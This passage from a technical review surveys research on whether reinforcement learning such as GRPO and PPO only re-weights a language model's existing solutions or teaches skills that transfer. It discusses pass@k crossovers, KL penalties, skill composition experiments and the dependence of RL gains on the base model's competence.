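| One operation, repeated | Rotation, then replacement | 0%, no gain | Gains of up to 6 points |
| One operation, repeated | Replacement, then rotation | 0%, no gain | Gains of up to 10 points |

In most rows, GRPO achieved nothing unless pretraining had included the new task. A small amount of data on the task was sometimes enough. When mixed operations made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, the model solved 75% of such problems before GRPO, so RL had little left to add. Other composition experiments have found that RL can teach new combinations of known skills, so this part of the result may not hold generally.

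GRPO usually helped most when a moderate share of the pretraining data was relevant to the task. The gain on seven-character strings was largest when they made up 12.5% of pretraining, and the gain on the second symbol set was largest at 25%. This resembles the peak in the formula. It also suggests that a small gain can mean either that the model had learned too little in pretraining or that it had already nearly mastered the task.

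The most striking test used a second set of symbols, with a replacement table that had the same structure but entirely new symbols. A model pretrained only on the first set scored 98% on it and 0% on the second, both before and after GRPO. A larger model of 0.5 billion parameters did no better. Even when pretraining had covered both sets, GRPO on the first worsened performance on the second, and the base and GRPO-trained models performed equally badly on otherwise familiar strings containing just one foreign symbol.

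Ni and colleagues compare this to writing the same algorithm in Python and in Java, which makes the test look fairer than it is. The table that maps one set of symbols to the other is arbitrary, so a model that has never met the second set cannot know which symbol replaces which. Even a person who fully understood the task would have to guess, and with 30 symbols, a random guess at a five-character answer would be right about once in 24 million attempts. The experiment clearly shows what happens when Q is practically zero, but it is weaker evidence about whether a reasoning skill can transfer to a language the model already reads.

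Two rows of the table do not fit the rule that prior exposure decides the outcome. With one replacement, GRPO produced a gain even though pretraining had contained only longer chains, which the researchers attribute to a single replacement being a component of those chains. With five-character strings, exposure did not help. The format required padding every string to eight places with plus signs. Even when five-character strings made up a third of the pretraining data, the model kept writing two plus signs instead of three, and GRPO did not correct this.

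### Competing formats in pretraining

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) also trained models from scratch, but on ordinary mathematics. The models had 150 million or one billion parameters, and their pretraining data combined mathematical documents with collections of worked problems in different formats. Solutions in TinyGSM are Python functions, those in OpenMathInstruct1 put code between special tags, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in plain language. The researchers could therefore tell from an answer's format which collection it resembled. They then used RL on GSM8K problems, mainly with PPO, an older relative of GRPO that uses a second network to estimate how good an answer is.

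After pretraining on all three collections, the smaller model answered in a mixture of formats. Within one pass through the RL data, it had switched almost exclusively to the TinyGSM format. Its accuracy rose most sharply during this switch. Pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training. GRPO also drove models towards a single format, though less stably.

Pretraining supplied the formats that RL amplified, but neither a format's starting frequency nor its starting accuracy predicted which one RL would favour in all three of the following models. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but converged on TinyGSM. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting proportions hardly changed and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, yet the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1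 and ended with lower accuracy. The one-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three collections came to favour plain language, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM.

The formula does not predict such a collapse either. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a prompt by the same factor, so two correct solutions in different formats should keep their relative frequencies. Strengthening the penalty by raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 brought the results closer to this prediction. The small model kept some plain-language answers and its pass@64 remained stable, while its pass@1 was similar to that under the weaker penalty.

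### Pass@k curves that cross

Yue and colleagues compared large public base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with their RL-trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, the base models caught up and then solved more. The same happened in programming and visual reasoning.

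They trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on those problems, on 821 others from the same source, and on MATH500, a separate benchmark they treated as out of distribution. Each cell below gives pass@1, then pass@256, in per cent.

| GRPO steps | Training problems | Held-out problems, same source | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
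| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

The first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 on all three sets, while pass@256 barely moved. This is consistent with re-weighting, since the model solves much the same problems but far more reliably. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the held-out ones, and pass@256 on the held-out problems fell by 4.4 points.

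Results on individual problems are similar. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model could have written the RL-trained model's solutions. For two AIME24 problems, the base model assigned those solutions perplexities in the lower part of the range for its own answers, so it was already likely to write them. Two problems are a small sample for a general claim about reasoning paths.

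*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared more RL-trained models with their base models, question by question, mostly with thousands of attempts per question. One was ProRL-1.5B-v2, which was trained with an unusually long RL run. Its base model had already received SFT on worked solutions from a larger model. Both models solved 2,388 of the 3,404 questions, and neither solved 793. The base model alone solved 175, and the RL-trained model alone solved 48.

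Some of the single-attempt gains were still very large. An earlier version of ProRL raised accuracy on a hard graph-colouring task from 12% to 96%, but both it and its base model reached 100% when given 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and the RL-trained model 30%.

Wu and colleagues report more losses than gains in all eight of their model comparisons, but some of the differences were small. One 14-billion-parameter model lost 23 questions and gained 16, and a vision-language model lost 4 and gained 3. Chance could easily account for differences of that size, because a model that rarely solves a question may succeed in one batch of attempts and fail in the next. The imbalance is much clearer for ProRL. It also grew during a separate run, which Wu and colleagues tested with 256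 attempts per question. Between steps 30 and 300, the number of olympiad problems gained fell from 13 to 5, and the number lost rose from 22 to 61.

### Effects on other prompts

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so it does not account for the weights that all prompts share. It cannot explain even the crossing curves, which people often cite in support of the re-weighting view. Because f(Q) is never lower than Q, the formula implies that no prompt becomes harder and that pass@k cannot fall for any k. The losses that Yue and Wu and their colleagues measured must therefore have another cause.

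Interference between problems is a plausible cause of this narrowing. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, report that learning to solve some training problems makes correct solutions to others less likely. They also find that RL mostly reinforces solutions to problems that the base model already solves often, while suppressing rarer successes. Training mainly on problems with a low initial success rate improved pass@k in their experiments, which suggests that part of the narrowing comes from the choice of training data.

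Shared weights can also help. Zhao and colleagues tested their one-billion-parameter models on MATH-500, a harder set than the GSM8K problems used for RL. Accuracy rose for every pretraining mixture:

| Worked problems in pretraining | MATH-500 before RL | MATH-500 after RL on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 (four passes) | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
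| All three collections | 33.4% | 43.8% |

The mixtures with OpenMathInstruct2, which includes problems modelled on those in MATH, gained about ten points, and the other two mixtures gained four or five. On the even harder AIME problems, pass@1 improved little or not at all.

Advocates of re-weighting can reasonably reply that transfer to prompts not used in RL also depends on pretraining. In the string experiments, GRPO on problems with two replacements improved performance on problems with three only if pretraining had included some with three. But the theorem does not imply these experimental findings. It does not predict the size or direction of the change on a prompt that RL never used, as a theory of out-of-distribution generalisation must.

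### Training without the KL penalty

The formula also assumes a KL penalty, which many current training runs omit, including most of those by Yue and colleagues. As β approaches zero, a grows without limit and f(Q) approaches 1 for any Q above zero, so the only constraint left is that f(0) = 0.

Defenders of this view can point out that the observed pattern does not depend on the penalty for moving away from the base model. Yue and colleagues added this penalty with β at 0.001 and found a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128 than without it. This is surprising, since the penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's range. Zhao and colleagues found that models trained with β at 0 and at 0.001 performed about equally well and settled on the same format. Only their stronger setting of 0.01 preserved some variety.

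This reply preserves the experimental claim, but the formula then explains little. Even when researchers keep the penalty, they often make it very weak. Ni and colleagues used a β of 0.005 in three of their four string experiments, so *a* is e^200, or about 7 × 10^86. Under the best policy at that setting, the 100-word solution with an initial probability of 8 × 10^−31 would become almost certain. The largest gain would come at a Q of about 4 × 10^−44, but in the experiments GRPO helped most when the model was already partly competent.

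A better explanation for the failures is that the model must sample a correct answer before training can reinforce it. If each of the 60 training steps in these experiments used 64 prompts with eight answers each, a run produced about 31,000 answers. A correct answer with a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled would probably never have appeared.

This version of the argument does not depend on a penalty, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that rare solutions are hard to find rather than impossible, so more attempts might find some of them. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of answers per prompt from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, although the base model still ended with the higher score.

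### Zero successes and zero probability

Q is almost never exactly zero. Wu and colleagues point out that the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities gives every possible next word, and hence every possible answer, some chance. Ni and colleagues accept this but argue that a tiny Q still limits the gain. Testing also cannot confirm that Q is zero. Even 8,192 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 0.04%, with 95% confidence.

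In the string experiments, for example, the models pretrained on two and three replacements scored 0% on one replacement before GRPO, which then raised the score by 6 points. The test used a sampling setting that nearly always selects the most probable next character, so it could easily have missed correct answers that the models would have given occasionally.

Wu and colleagues therefore define a model's "empirical support" as the questions it solves at least once in a stated number of attempts. Experiments can then test the claim that RL rarely adds to this set. The claim mostly holds for the models they tested, with some exceptions. ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics. The earlier ProRL model kept its lead over the base model on three families of puzzles, up to the largest number of attempts shown.

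The re-weighting view risks becoming impossible to refute unless its proponents set a minimum probability for a solution to count as already present, because any success after RL could have had a minute probability beforehand. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, counts both a solution that appears once in five attempts and one that appears once in 100,000 as amplification, but notes that they pose very different problems for training. For someone deciding whether to run RL on a new task, that difference matters more than whether the rarer solution was technically present.

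### Lucky answers

One objection to the crossing curves is that they are partly due to luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get about 64% of the problems right at least once. Luck probably helps the base model more, since its answers vary more. Wu and colleagues found that RL concentrated final answers on fewer values in every comparison they made.

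Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection. Besides reading solutions to GSM8K problems, they examined the hardest AIME24 problems that each model had solved. The base model had solved seven, of which one was ambiguous and five had at least one sound derivation. The RL-trained model had solved six, four of them soundly. Yue and colleagues also removed the problems that the base model could occasionally answer without writing out any reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 of the 30 problems looked much as before.

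These checks show that many of the base model's rare successes are genuine. They do not settle which model can solve more of the hardest problems, because the difference between five sound cases and four is too small. The programming results answer the objection better, because luck has little effect on them and the base models still overtook the RL-trained ones.

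## The view that reinforcement learning teaches skills that transfer

Other researchers hold that RL can teach a model a new skill, which it can then use on problems unlike those in training. They accept that RL often only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but argue that this happens when the training problems provide no incentive to learn anything else. Their best evidence comes from experiments that first confirm a model has each part of a skill, then test whether RL teaches it to combine them.

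### Combining string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 25 functions that change a string of characters, for instance by reversing it or removing its vowels. Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so a model could not use the name to guess what the function did.

The base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first learned the functions one at a time. The researchers showed it the code of a function, collected its correct predictions of the output, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it had to remember what each function name stood for. They then divided the functions into two groups and used combinations from one group for RL and combinations from the other for the tests, so the model was never rewarded during RL for a combination that appeared in the tests. The reward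 depended only on whether the final string was correct, and there was no KL penalty.

One problem asked for func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). The innermost function comes first:

- func_2 removes vowels, which turns htoek into htk;
- func_14 doubles every character, which turns htk into hhttkk;
- func_10 alternates lower and upper case, which turns hhttkk into hHtTkK.

Before RL, the model applied only one function, confused func_14 with func_10, and answered hToEk. After RL on single functions, it left out the doubling and answered hTk. After RL on pairs of functions, it began by doubling the original string, vowels included, then returned to the correct order, repeated several steps, and reached hHtTkK.

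RL on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and close to zero on three or more functions. RL on pairs produced 64% accuracy on new pairs. It also raised accuracy on three functions from about 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%, although training used no more than two functions at a time. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers to the same pairs achieved far less.

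Training with RL on pairs also changed the kinds of errors the model made. Yuan and colleagues used another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to classify answers to the three-function problems. Without RL on pairs, most answers ignored the combination, and most of the others misread it. After RL on pairs, no answer ignored it, and the most common failure was a mistake in one of the individual functions.

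Another possible explanation for these results is that RL restored a skill Llama already had. Llama's pretraining data almost certainly included a lot of code with nested functions, but each of the 116,000 fine-tuning examples involved a single function. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to stop after one function, and RL on pairs may then have removed that habit. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with their code in the prompt, would show how much of the skill it had at the start.

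### Problems the base model rarely solves

Yuan and colleagues also compared the models over as many as 1,024 attempts per problem. On problems with one or two functions, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics, but the gap widened on deeper combinations. With five functions, the model trained on both single functions and pairs led by about 4 percentage points on a single attempt and by about 25 with 1,024 attempts. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies missed such learning because they used problems that the base model could already solve.

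However, a widening gap does not rule out re-weighting. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, and RL raises this to once in 1,000. The difference in pass@1 is about 0.1 percentage points, but with 1,024 attempts the RL-trained model succeeds about 64% of the time and the base model about 1%. With a million attempts, both would almost always succeed. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that any reasonable model would solve everything with unlimited attempts, and they use a budget of about 1,000 as a practical limit.

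The stronger argument that RL taught a new skill is that the gains extended to functions and depths that RL had never rewarded. The formula for the optimal policy does not predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. RL may still need some initial success, since the base model could solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, which gave RL correct answers to reinforce. What the model learned from those answers also worked on problems it had hardly ever solved.

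### From strings to arithmetic

Yuan and colleagues used Countdown to test whether the skill was limited to strings. In this puzzle, the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For the numbers 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, one solution is 95 + 18 − 14. None of the four models they compared had been trained with RL on Countdown.

| Skills learned before RL | RL on string functions | Accuracy with three numbers |
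|---|---|---|
| Strings only | Single functions and pairs | Complete failure |
| Strings and basic Countdown | None | About 17% |
| Strings and basic Countdown | Single functions | About 20% |
| Strings and basic Countdown | Single functions and pairs | About 35% |

With four numbers, the last model reached about 6% and the others stayed near zero. The last two rows are the most informative comparison because both models had RL on strings and differed only in whether it included pairs. Practice in combining string functions improved arithmetic, but only in a model that already had the basic arithmetic skill.

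It is less clear what the model transferred. A string problem specifies the steps, which the model only has to carry out in order, whereas in Countdown the model must find the steps itself. The two tasks probably share a general skill, such as tracking intermediate results or continuing until every part of the problem has been dealt with.

### When RL does and does not teach combination

Sun and colleagues found that models trained on separate mathematical skills mostly failed to combine them. Yuan and colleagues reply that such training never rewards combining skills, and their own training run on single functions failed in the same way. Sun and colleagues accept that RL can help a model combine skills if the skills are closely related and joint training reinforces them enough.

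*Composition-RL* applies the remedy to existing training problems. The researchers behind *Composition-RL* (2026) joined such problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and compared this with RL on the original problems. On test problems with three linked parts, average accuracy was much higher after training on pairs:

| Model size (parameters) | RL on original problems | RL on joined pairs |
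|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Some of this difference may come from familiarity with the joined format, but the paper also reports gains on standard tests, which do not use that format.

In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on combined problems was not enough on its own. The model could already do individual calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, but RL on chains of three to five calculations helped only if the preceding SFT had included some two-part chains. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results on string functions. The starting success rate may explain the difference, since RL on string functions began with pairs that the model could sometimes solve, whereas a model with no practice in chaining may never complete a chain of three.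 Qu likewise found that models able to perform every part of a task reliably could fail to improve if they never sampled a complete solution.

Models can learn to combine skills in some arrangements without becoming equally good at all of them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and analysed the structure of their solutions. The models generalised to puzzles with more numbers and to structures absent from training. They mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones. They remained weak on expressions with the nesting on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), perhaps because a model writing from left to right must commit to the first number before it has worked out the rest.

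### Long training runs

Short training runs may understate what RL can do if it needs time to find new solutions. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. ProRL, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to show that it can.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, describes the prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. The training used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took some 16,000 GPU-hours over eight successive runs.

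The training kept a weak KL penalty, which would have increasingly held the model back as it moved away from its starting point. To counter this, the researchers reset the penalty's reference point to a recent version of the model when progress stalled or performance dropped. In the formula for the optimal policy, each stage can multiply the odds of a correct answer by a factor *a*, so *n* stages can multiply them by *a^n*, which could gradually make a rare solution common.

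The reported gains in single-attempt accuracy were 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Long and varied training can therefore improve a small model in many areas, but these results are weak evidence of transfer because all five areas were in the training data. The puzzles came from a collection of 96 task types that the researchers also used for training.

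The evidence from repeated sampling is mixed. Wu and colleagues, including Liu and three other ProRL developers, found that ProRL gained some solutions its base model lacked, mostly outside mathematics, but lost a larger number that the base model had. Prolonged RL therefore seems able to add solutions on some kinds of task without expanding the model's overall range. Qu also cites work in which RL on unfinished pretraining checkpoints raised success over many attempts, so the starting point may matter as much as the length of training.

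### How a reward can select a way of working

Transfer between such different tasks requires RL to strengthen something more general than the answers. One proposal is that RL selects ways of working, such as splitting a problem into parts or checking a result.

Because GRPO credits whole answers, a single answer does not reveal which step helped. Over many answers, however, useful steps occur more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, express this in a formula. Let p(s) be the model's chance of eventually succeeding after it has written the text s. If the next word changes the text from s to s′, the credit for that word is

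p(s′) − p(s).

For large groups, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the average GRPO update equals the update these credits would produce, divided by √(p₀(1 − p₀)), where p₀ is the probability of success at the start of the problem.

Suppose a model starts 40% of its attempts by setting up equations, which leads to a correct answer 70% of the time. It starts the other 60% by guessing, which works 20% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. Starting with equations gets a credit of 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.30, and starting with a guess gets 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. Training therefore favours starting with equations, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

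A model can decide to set up equations in many subjects, while the numbers and names change from problem to problem. RL on varied problems should therefore strengthen that decision more consistently than any particular content. The decision can spread to another subject only if the model also represents it in a similar way there. The Countdown result suggests that this sometimes happens, but the formula does not guarantee it, because it covers only the training problems.

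### A strategy that fails to transfer

Pang and Wang also provide the main counter-example. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function and one of its outputs, and asked it for inputs that would produce that output. All inputs and outputs were strings of digits.

Some functions are invertible, meaning each output comes from exactly one input. One of these reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0. Given the output 694, a solver subtracts 1 from each digit to get 583, then reverses it to get the input, 385.

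Other functions are non-invertible, and several inputs lead to the same output. One of these replaces each digit with its absolute difference from the next, treating the first digit as the one after the last. If the output is 123 and the unknown input is abc, then

|a − b| = 1, |b − c| = 2 and |c − a| = 3.

If a = 0, then b = 1 and c = 3. These values also satisfy the third equation, so 013 is a solution. Adding 1 to every digit gives another, 124. There are 14 solutions in all.

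Pang and Wang call this method derivation, as opposed to enumeration, in which the model guesses whole strings and checks each one. In the main training run, the model had to give two inputs each time for 18 non-invertible functions with outputs of four to six digits. On six new functions with the same settings, the trained model scored about 91% and used derivation in 85% of its responses. It had therefore learned a method that worked on functions it had not practised.

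They then made the problems harder in four ways:

- **More answers.** The problem asked for three to six inputs.
- **Longer outputs.** The output had six to ten digits.
- **Both changes together.**
- **Length change.** The input and output had different lengths, unlike in training.

With more answers, accuracy stayed above 80%. On the other three tests, the share of derivation fell below 50%. Most failures came from the model enumerating strings in a loop until it ran out of space. Accuracy was lowest on the length-change test, at 6%. This test changed more than length, since all its functions used remainders after division by 5, and the published example also had a nine-digit output and asked for three inputs.

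In a second run, half of the training problems used invertible functions and asked for the single correct input. These problems were less like the tests, which all required several answers. In-distribution accuracy was about the same as in the first run, but the model did better under distribution shift. The researchers repeated both runs twice and got the following results on the length-change test.

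| Run | Accuracy, non-invertible only | Accuracy, mixed training | Derivation, non-invertible only | Derivation, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6.0% | 25.2% | 48.0% | 91.6% |
| First repeat | 5.7% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 95.1% |
| Second repeat | 4.1% | 18.3% | 50.8% | 93.2% |

The mixture almost completely restored derivation, but about three-quarters of the credit for correct answers was still missing. The change of strategy also cannot explain the whole improvement. In the main run without the mixture, derivations were at most 6.0 / 48.0 = 12.5% accurate on average. At that rate, raising their share to 91.6% would have produced an accuracy of about 11%, less than half of what the mixed model achieved. Mixed training therefore also improved how well the model carried out derivations, unless the first model used derivation on unusually hard problems.

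### Bits of information per step

Pang and Wang explain the advantage of derivation by how quickly each strategy narrows the search. If there are N possible answers and M of them are correct, finding a correct one requires

D = log₂(N / M)

bits of information. One bit halves the number of candidates. In the example with output 123, there are 1,000 possible three-digit inputs and 14 solutions, so D = log₂(1,000 / 14) = 6.2 bits. Each equation supplies a substantial part of this:

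| Step | Candidates left | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | |
| \|a − b\| = 1 | 180 | 2.5 bits |
| \|b − c\| = 2 | 30 | 2.6 bits |
| \|c − a\| = 3 | 14 | 1.1 bits |

Ruling out one of 1,000 candidates gains only 0.0014 bits. The difference between enumeration and derivation grows with the length of the string, because an extra digit adds one equation to a derivation but multiplies the number of possible strings by ten. If a response has room for T steps and each supplies at most B bits, it can solve a problem that needs D bits only if T × B is at least D. Enumeration reaches that limit at much shorter string lengths than derivation does.

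Guessing earns less reward during training on problems with only one correct answer. In the earlier example, suppose that guessing never works because only one input is correct. Overall success falls to 0.28, the credit for starting with equations rises to +0.42, and the credit for guessing falls to −0.28. The gap widens from 0.50 to 0.70, so training favours derivation more strongly.

The researchers tested this explanation with two other changes. In one run they cut the maximum response length from about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 5,000, and in another they forbade certain digits in the answer, which left fewer correct solutions. Both changes increased the use of derivation, as predicted. However, the model trained on an even mix of problems was still the most accurate overall. When three-quarters of the training problems were invertible, the model used derivation even more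 but made more errors in carrying it out and sometimes gave too few answers.

The theory explains why derivation is more effective and why one-answer problems reward it, but not why a model that usually derives on familiar problems switches to guessing on harder ones, where guessing is even less likely to work. To investigate this, Pang and Wang trained a simple classifier to predict the strategy from the model's internal activity. For the model without the mixture, the classifier beat its baseline before the model had written any reasoning, while for the mixed model it did so only after the model had analysed the function. The first model may therefore choose its strategy out of habit. But it has already read the whole problem by then, so its choice could still depend on the problem's content.

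### Other explanations for the improvement

Greater variety or difficulty in training is unlikely to explain why the invertible problems helped. Pang and Wang tested variety by adding more non-invertible functions instead, which did not produce the same benefit. Difficulty is an unlikely cause because the mixed run earned lower rewards early in training but slightly higher ones by the end. Mixing also helped with another set of non-invertible functions, although those were easier and the original model lost less accuracy on them.

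All the main results come from one base model, which the researchers chose because RL could teach it the task without making it nearly perfect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the in-distribution test after the same kind of training, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after 20 steps. The experiment therefore shows that a learned strategy can disappear under distribution shift, but it does not measure how often this happens in other models.

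Evidence of wider transfer is limited. Without any training on mathematics, the mixed model averaged 39.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.1% for the base model and 35.9% for the model trained only on non-invertible functions. Most of the gain over the base model came from three small competition sets. The mixed model solved 32 of their 100 problems and the base model solved 23. On MATH500, the mixed model scored 75.8% and the base model 76.0%.

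### Choosing problems for the strategy they reward

The sharp drop in derivation weakens the claim that a skill will carry over to wherever it is useful. But a low score on an unfamiliar test does not prove that RL failed to teach the skill. The model trained on non-invertible functions still derived answers in about half of its responses on the length-change test, so it had the skill. Researchers have to examine a model's reasoning as well as its score to tell whether it lacks a skill or didn't use it.

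The experiments also suggest choosing training problems on which shortcuts rarely earn a reward. A model can solve single-function problems without learning to combine functions, but it cannot solve problems that pair functions that way. It is also much more likely to guess a correct input when there are many than when there is only one. In both cases, the problems that left less room for shortcuts were more useful for training, though in the second case they looked less like the test. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports the same approach for combined skills. It reports that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills might not be enough for combined tasks, and recommends multi-step problems with checkable results.

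This approach requires a developer to know which strategy is best and to find problems on which the alternatives fail. That is fairly easy with string functions but much harder with open-ended tasks such as the Thai legal questions.

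## The view that the outcome depends on what the base model can already do

On a third view, the result of RL depends on how well the particular base model can already do the training problems, so the re-weighting and skill-learning views may each be right about different problems. When the model already solves a problem occasionally, RL makes it do so more often. When it can do every step but rarely combines them, RL may teach it to combine them. When it never produces a correct answer during training, the reward gives it nothing to learn from.

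### Problems at the edge of competence

Zhang and colleagues tested this view on models of 100 million parameters whose whole training they controlled. They generated arithmetic word problems and measured difficulty by the number of operations in the solution. An easy problem might state that a city has 3 high schools, the same number of elementary schools and 2 medical schools, and ask for the total. The hardest problems needed 20 operations.

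Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of these problems. Problems with 2 to 4 operations made up 20% of the data, those with 5 to 7 made up 30%, and those with 8 to 10 the other 50%. Given 128 attempts at each problem, the model solved nearly all problems with up to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then ran GRPO separately on four ranges of difficulty, using about 200,000 problems from each.

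The reward rose when the RL problems had 9 to 12 or 11 to 14 operations. It stalled on problems with 7 to 10 operations, which the model could already solve, and on those with 17 to 20, which the model could almost never solve. Zhang and colleagues call the range from 11 to 14 the model's "edge of competence". RL on that range raised pass@128 both within it and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, and the largest gain they report is 42%, apparently in percentage points. The gain on the longer problems is better evidence of transfer, because neither pretraining nor that RL run included problems of that length.

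On problems with up to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The base model's pass@128 was already close to 100% and could hardly have risen, so this result is only weak evidence that RL re-weights what the model can already do.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the RL problems at 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of pretraining problems that had 8 to 10. Models pretrained on more of these hard problems did better both before and after RL. RL added most when these problems made up an intermediate share of the pretraining data. At 20%, it raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. Ni and colleagues found a similar peak with strings of characters.

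### Whole solutions and separate steps

Few real tasks have a single dial for difficulty. Qu therefore proposes two measurements that a developer could make on any base model before RL:

- **Full-solution support** is how readily the model produces a complete correct solution. In practice, it is pass@k at the largest number of attempts the developer can afford.
- **Primitive coverage** is how reliably the model performs each step alone, when the prompt supplies the correct intermediate result and names the next operation. The weakest step sets the score. If a model succeeds at three steps 99%, 95% and 40% of the time, its coverage is 40%.

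Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Applying G first gives 78213 and then 82137. Each test problem combined two to four operations and used both F and G.

Before RL, Qu used SFT to teach small models either F alone or both operations separately. Some models also received 100 or 300 worked examples of combinations. Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, illustrates each of the three regimes in Qu's scheme:

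| Regime | Taught before RL | Accuracy on F / G alone | pass@64 before RL | pass@1 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | F, G and 300 combinations | 100% / 100% | 89.3% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Composition-limited | F and G separately | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Acquisition-limited | F only | 100% / 0% | 0% | 0% → 0% |

The remedy depends on the regime. Ordinary RL is enough for amplification. A composition-limited model may need examples of combined steps, easier problems at first, or rewards for partial progress. An acquisition-limited model first has to learn the missing step, for instance through SFT or mid-training.

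Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also mastered both operations separately but then learned nothing from RL. For both Qwen models, 100 examples of combinations were enough for RL to work, and pass@1 on new combinations rose from 6.4% to 45.2% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 4.6% to 31.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. This fits the result of Yuan and colleagues, whose model already had some success with pairs of functions before RL.

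Gemma-3-1B was an exception. Before RL, it too had mastered F and G but had solved none of the 150 held-out combinations in 64 attempts each. RL still raised its pass@1 to 47.6%, averaged over three runs. Gemma had already solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts before RL, and Qu found that these rare successes probably made the improvement possible.

### The methods a model tries first

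A model's starting success rate depends partly on which methods it tries and how well it carries them out. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined both in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Each problem described ten yes-or-no variables and gave the probabilities linking them. An association question asked what observing one variable reveals about another. An intervention question asked what would happen to a variable if someone fixed the value of another. A counterfactual question asked what would have happened if a variable had been set differently, given what actually happened.

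Suppose someone sets variable B to 0, and the question asks for the chance that A is 0. That chance is 0.83 if a third variable, C, is 0 and 0.22 if C is 1. C is 0 with probability 0.49. The solver has to average over both possibilities:

0.83 × 0.49 + 0.22 × 0.51 = 0.52.

Longer problems require this averaging over many variables, and Lu and colleagues accepted only answers within 0.01 of the correct probability.

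Each model was trained on one type of question and tested on all three. The SFT models were trained to state the answer without reasoning. At 7 and 32 billion parameters, RL beat SFT on association and intervention questions when the model had been trained on the same type. It also beat SFT when the test questions were of a different type from those in training. Part of this advantage came from reasoning, since a 32-billion-parameter model without this training beat the SFT version on association and intervention questions when it wrote out its reasoning.

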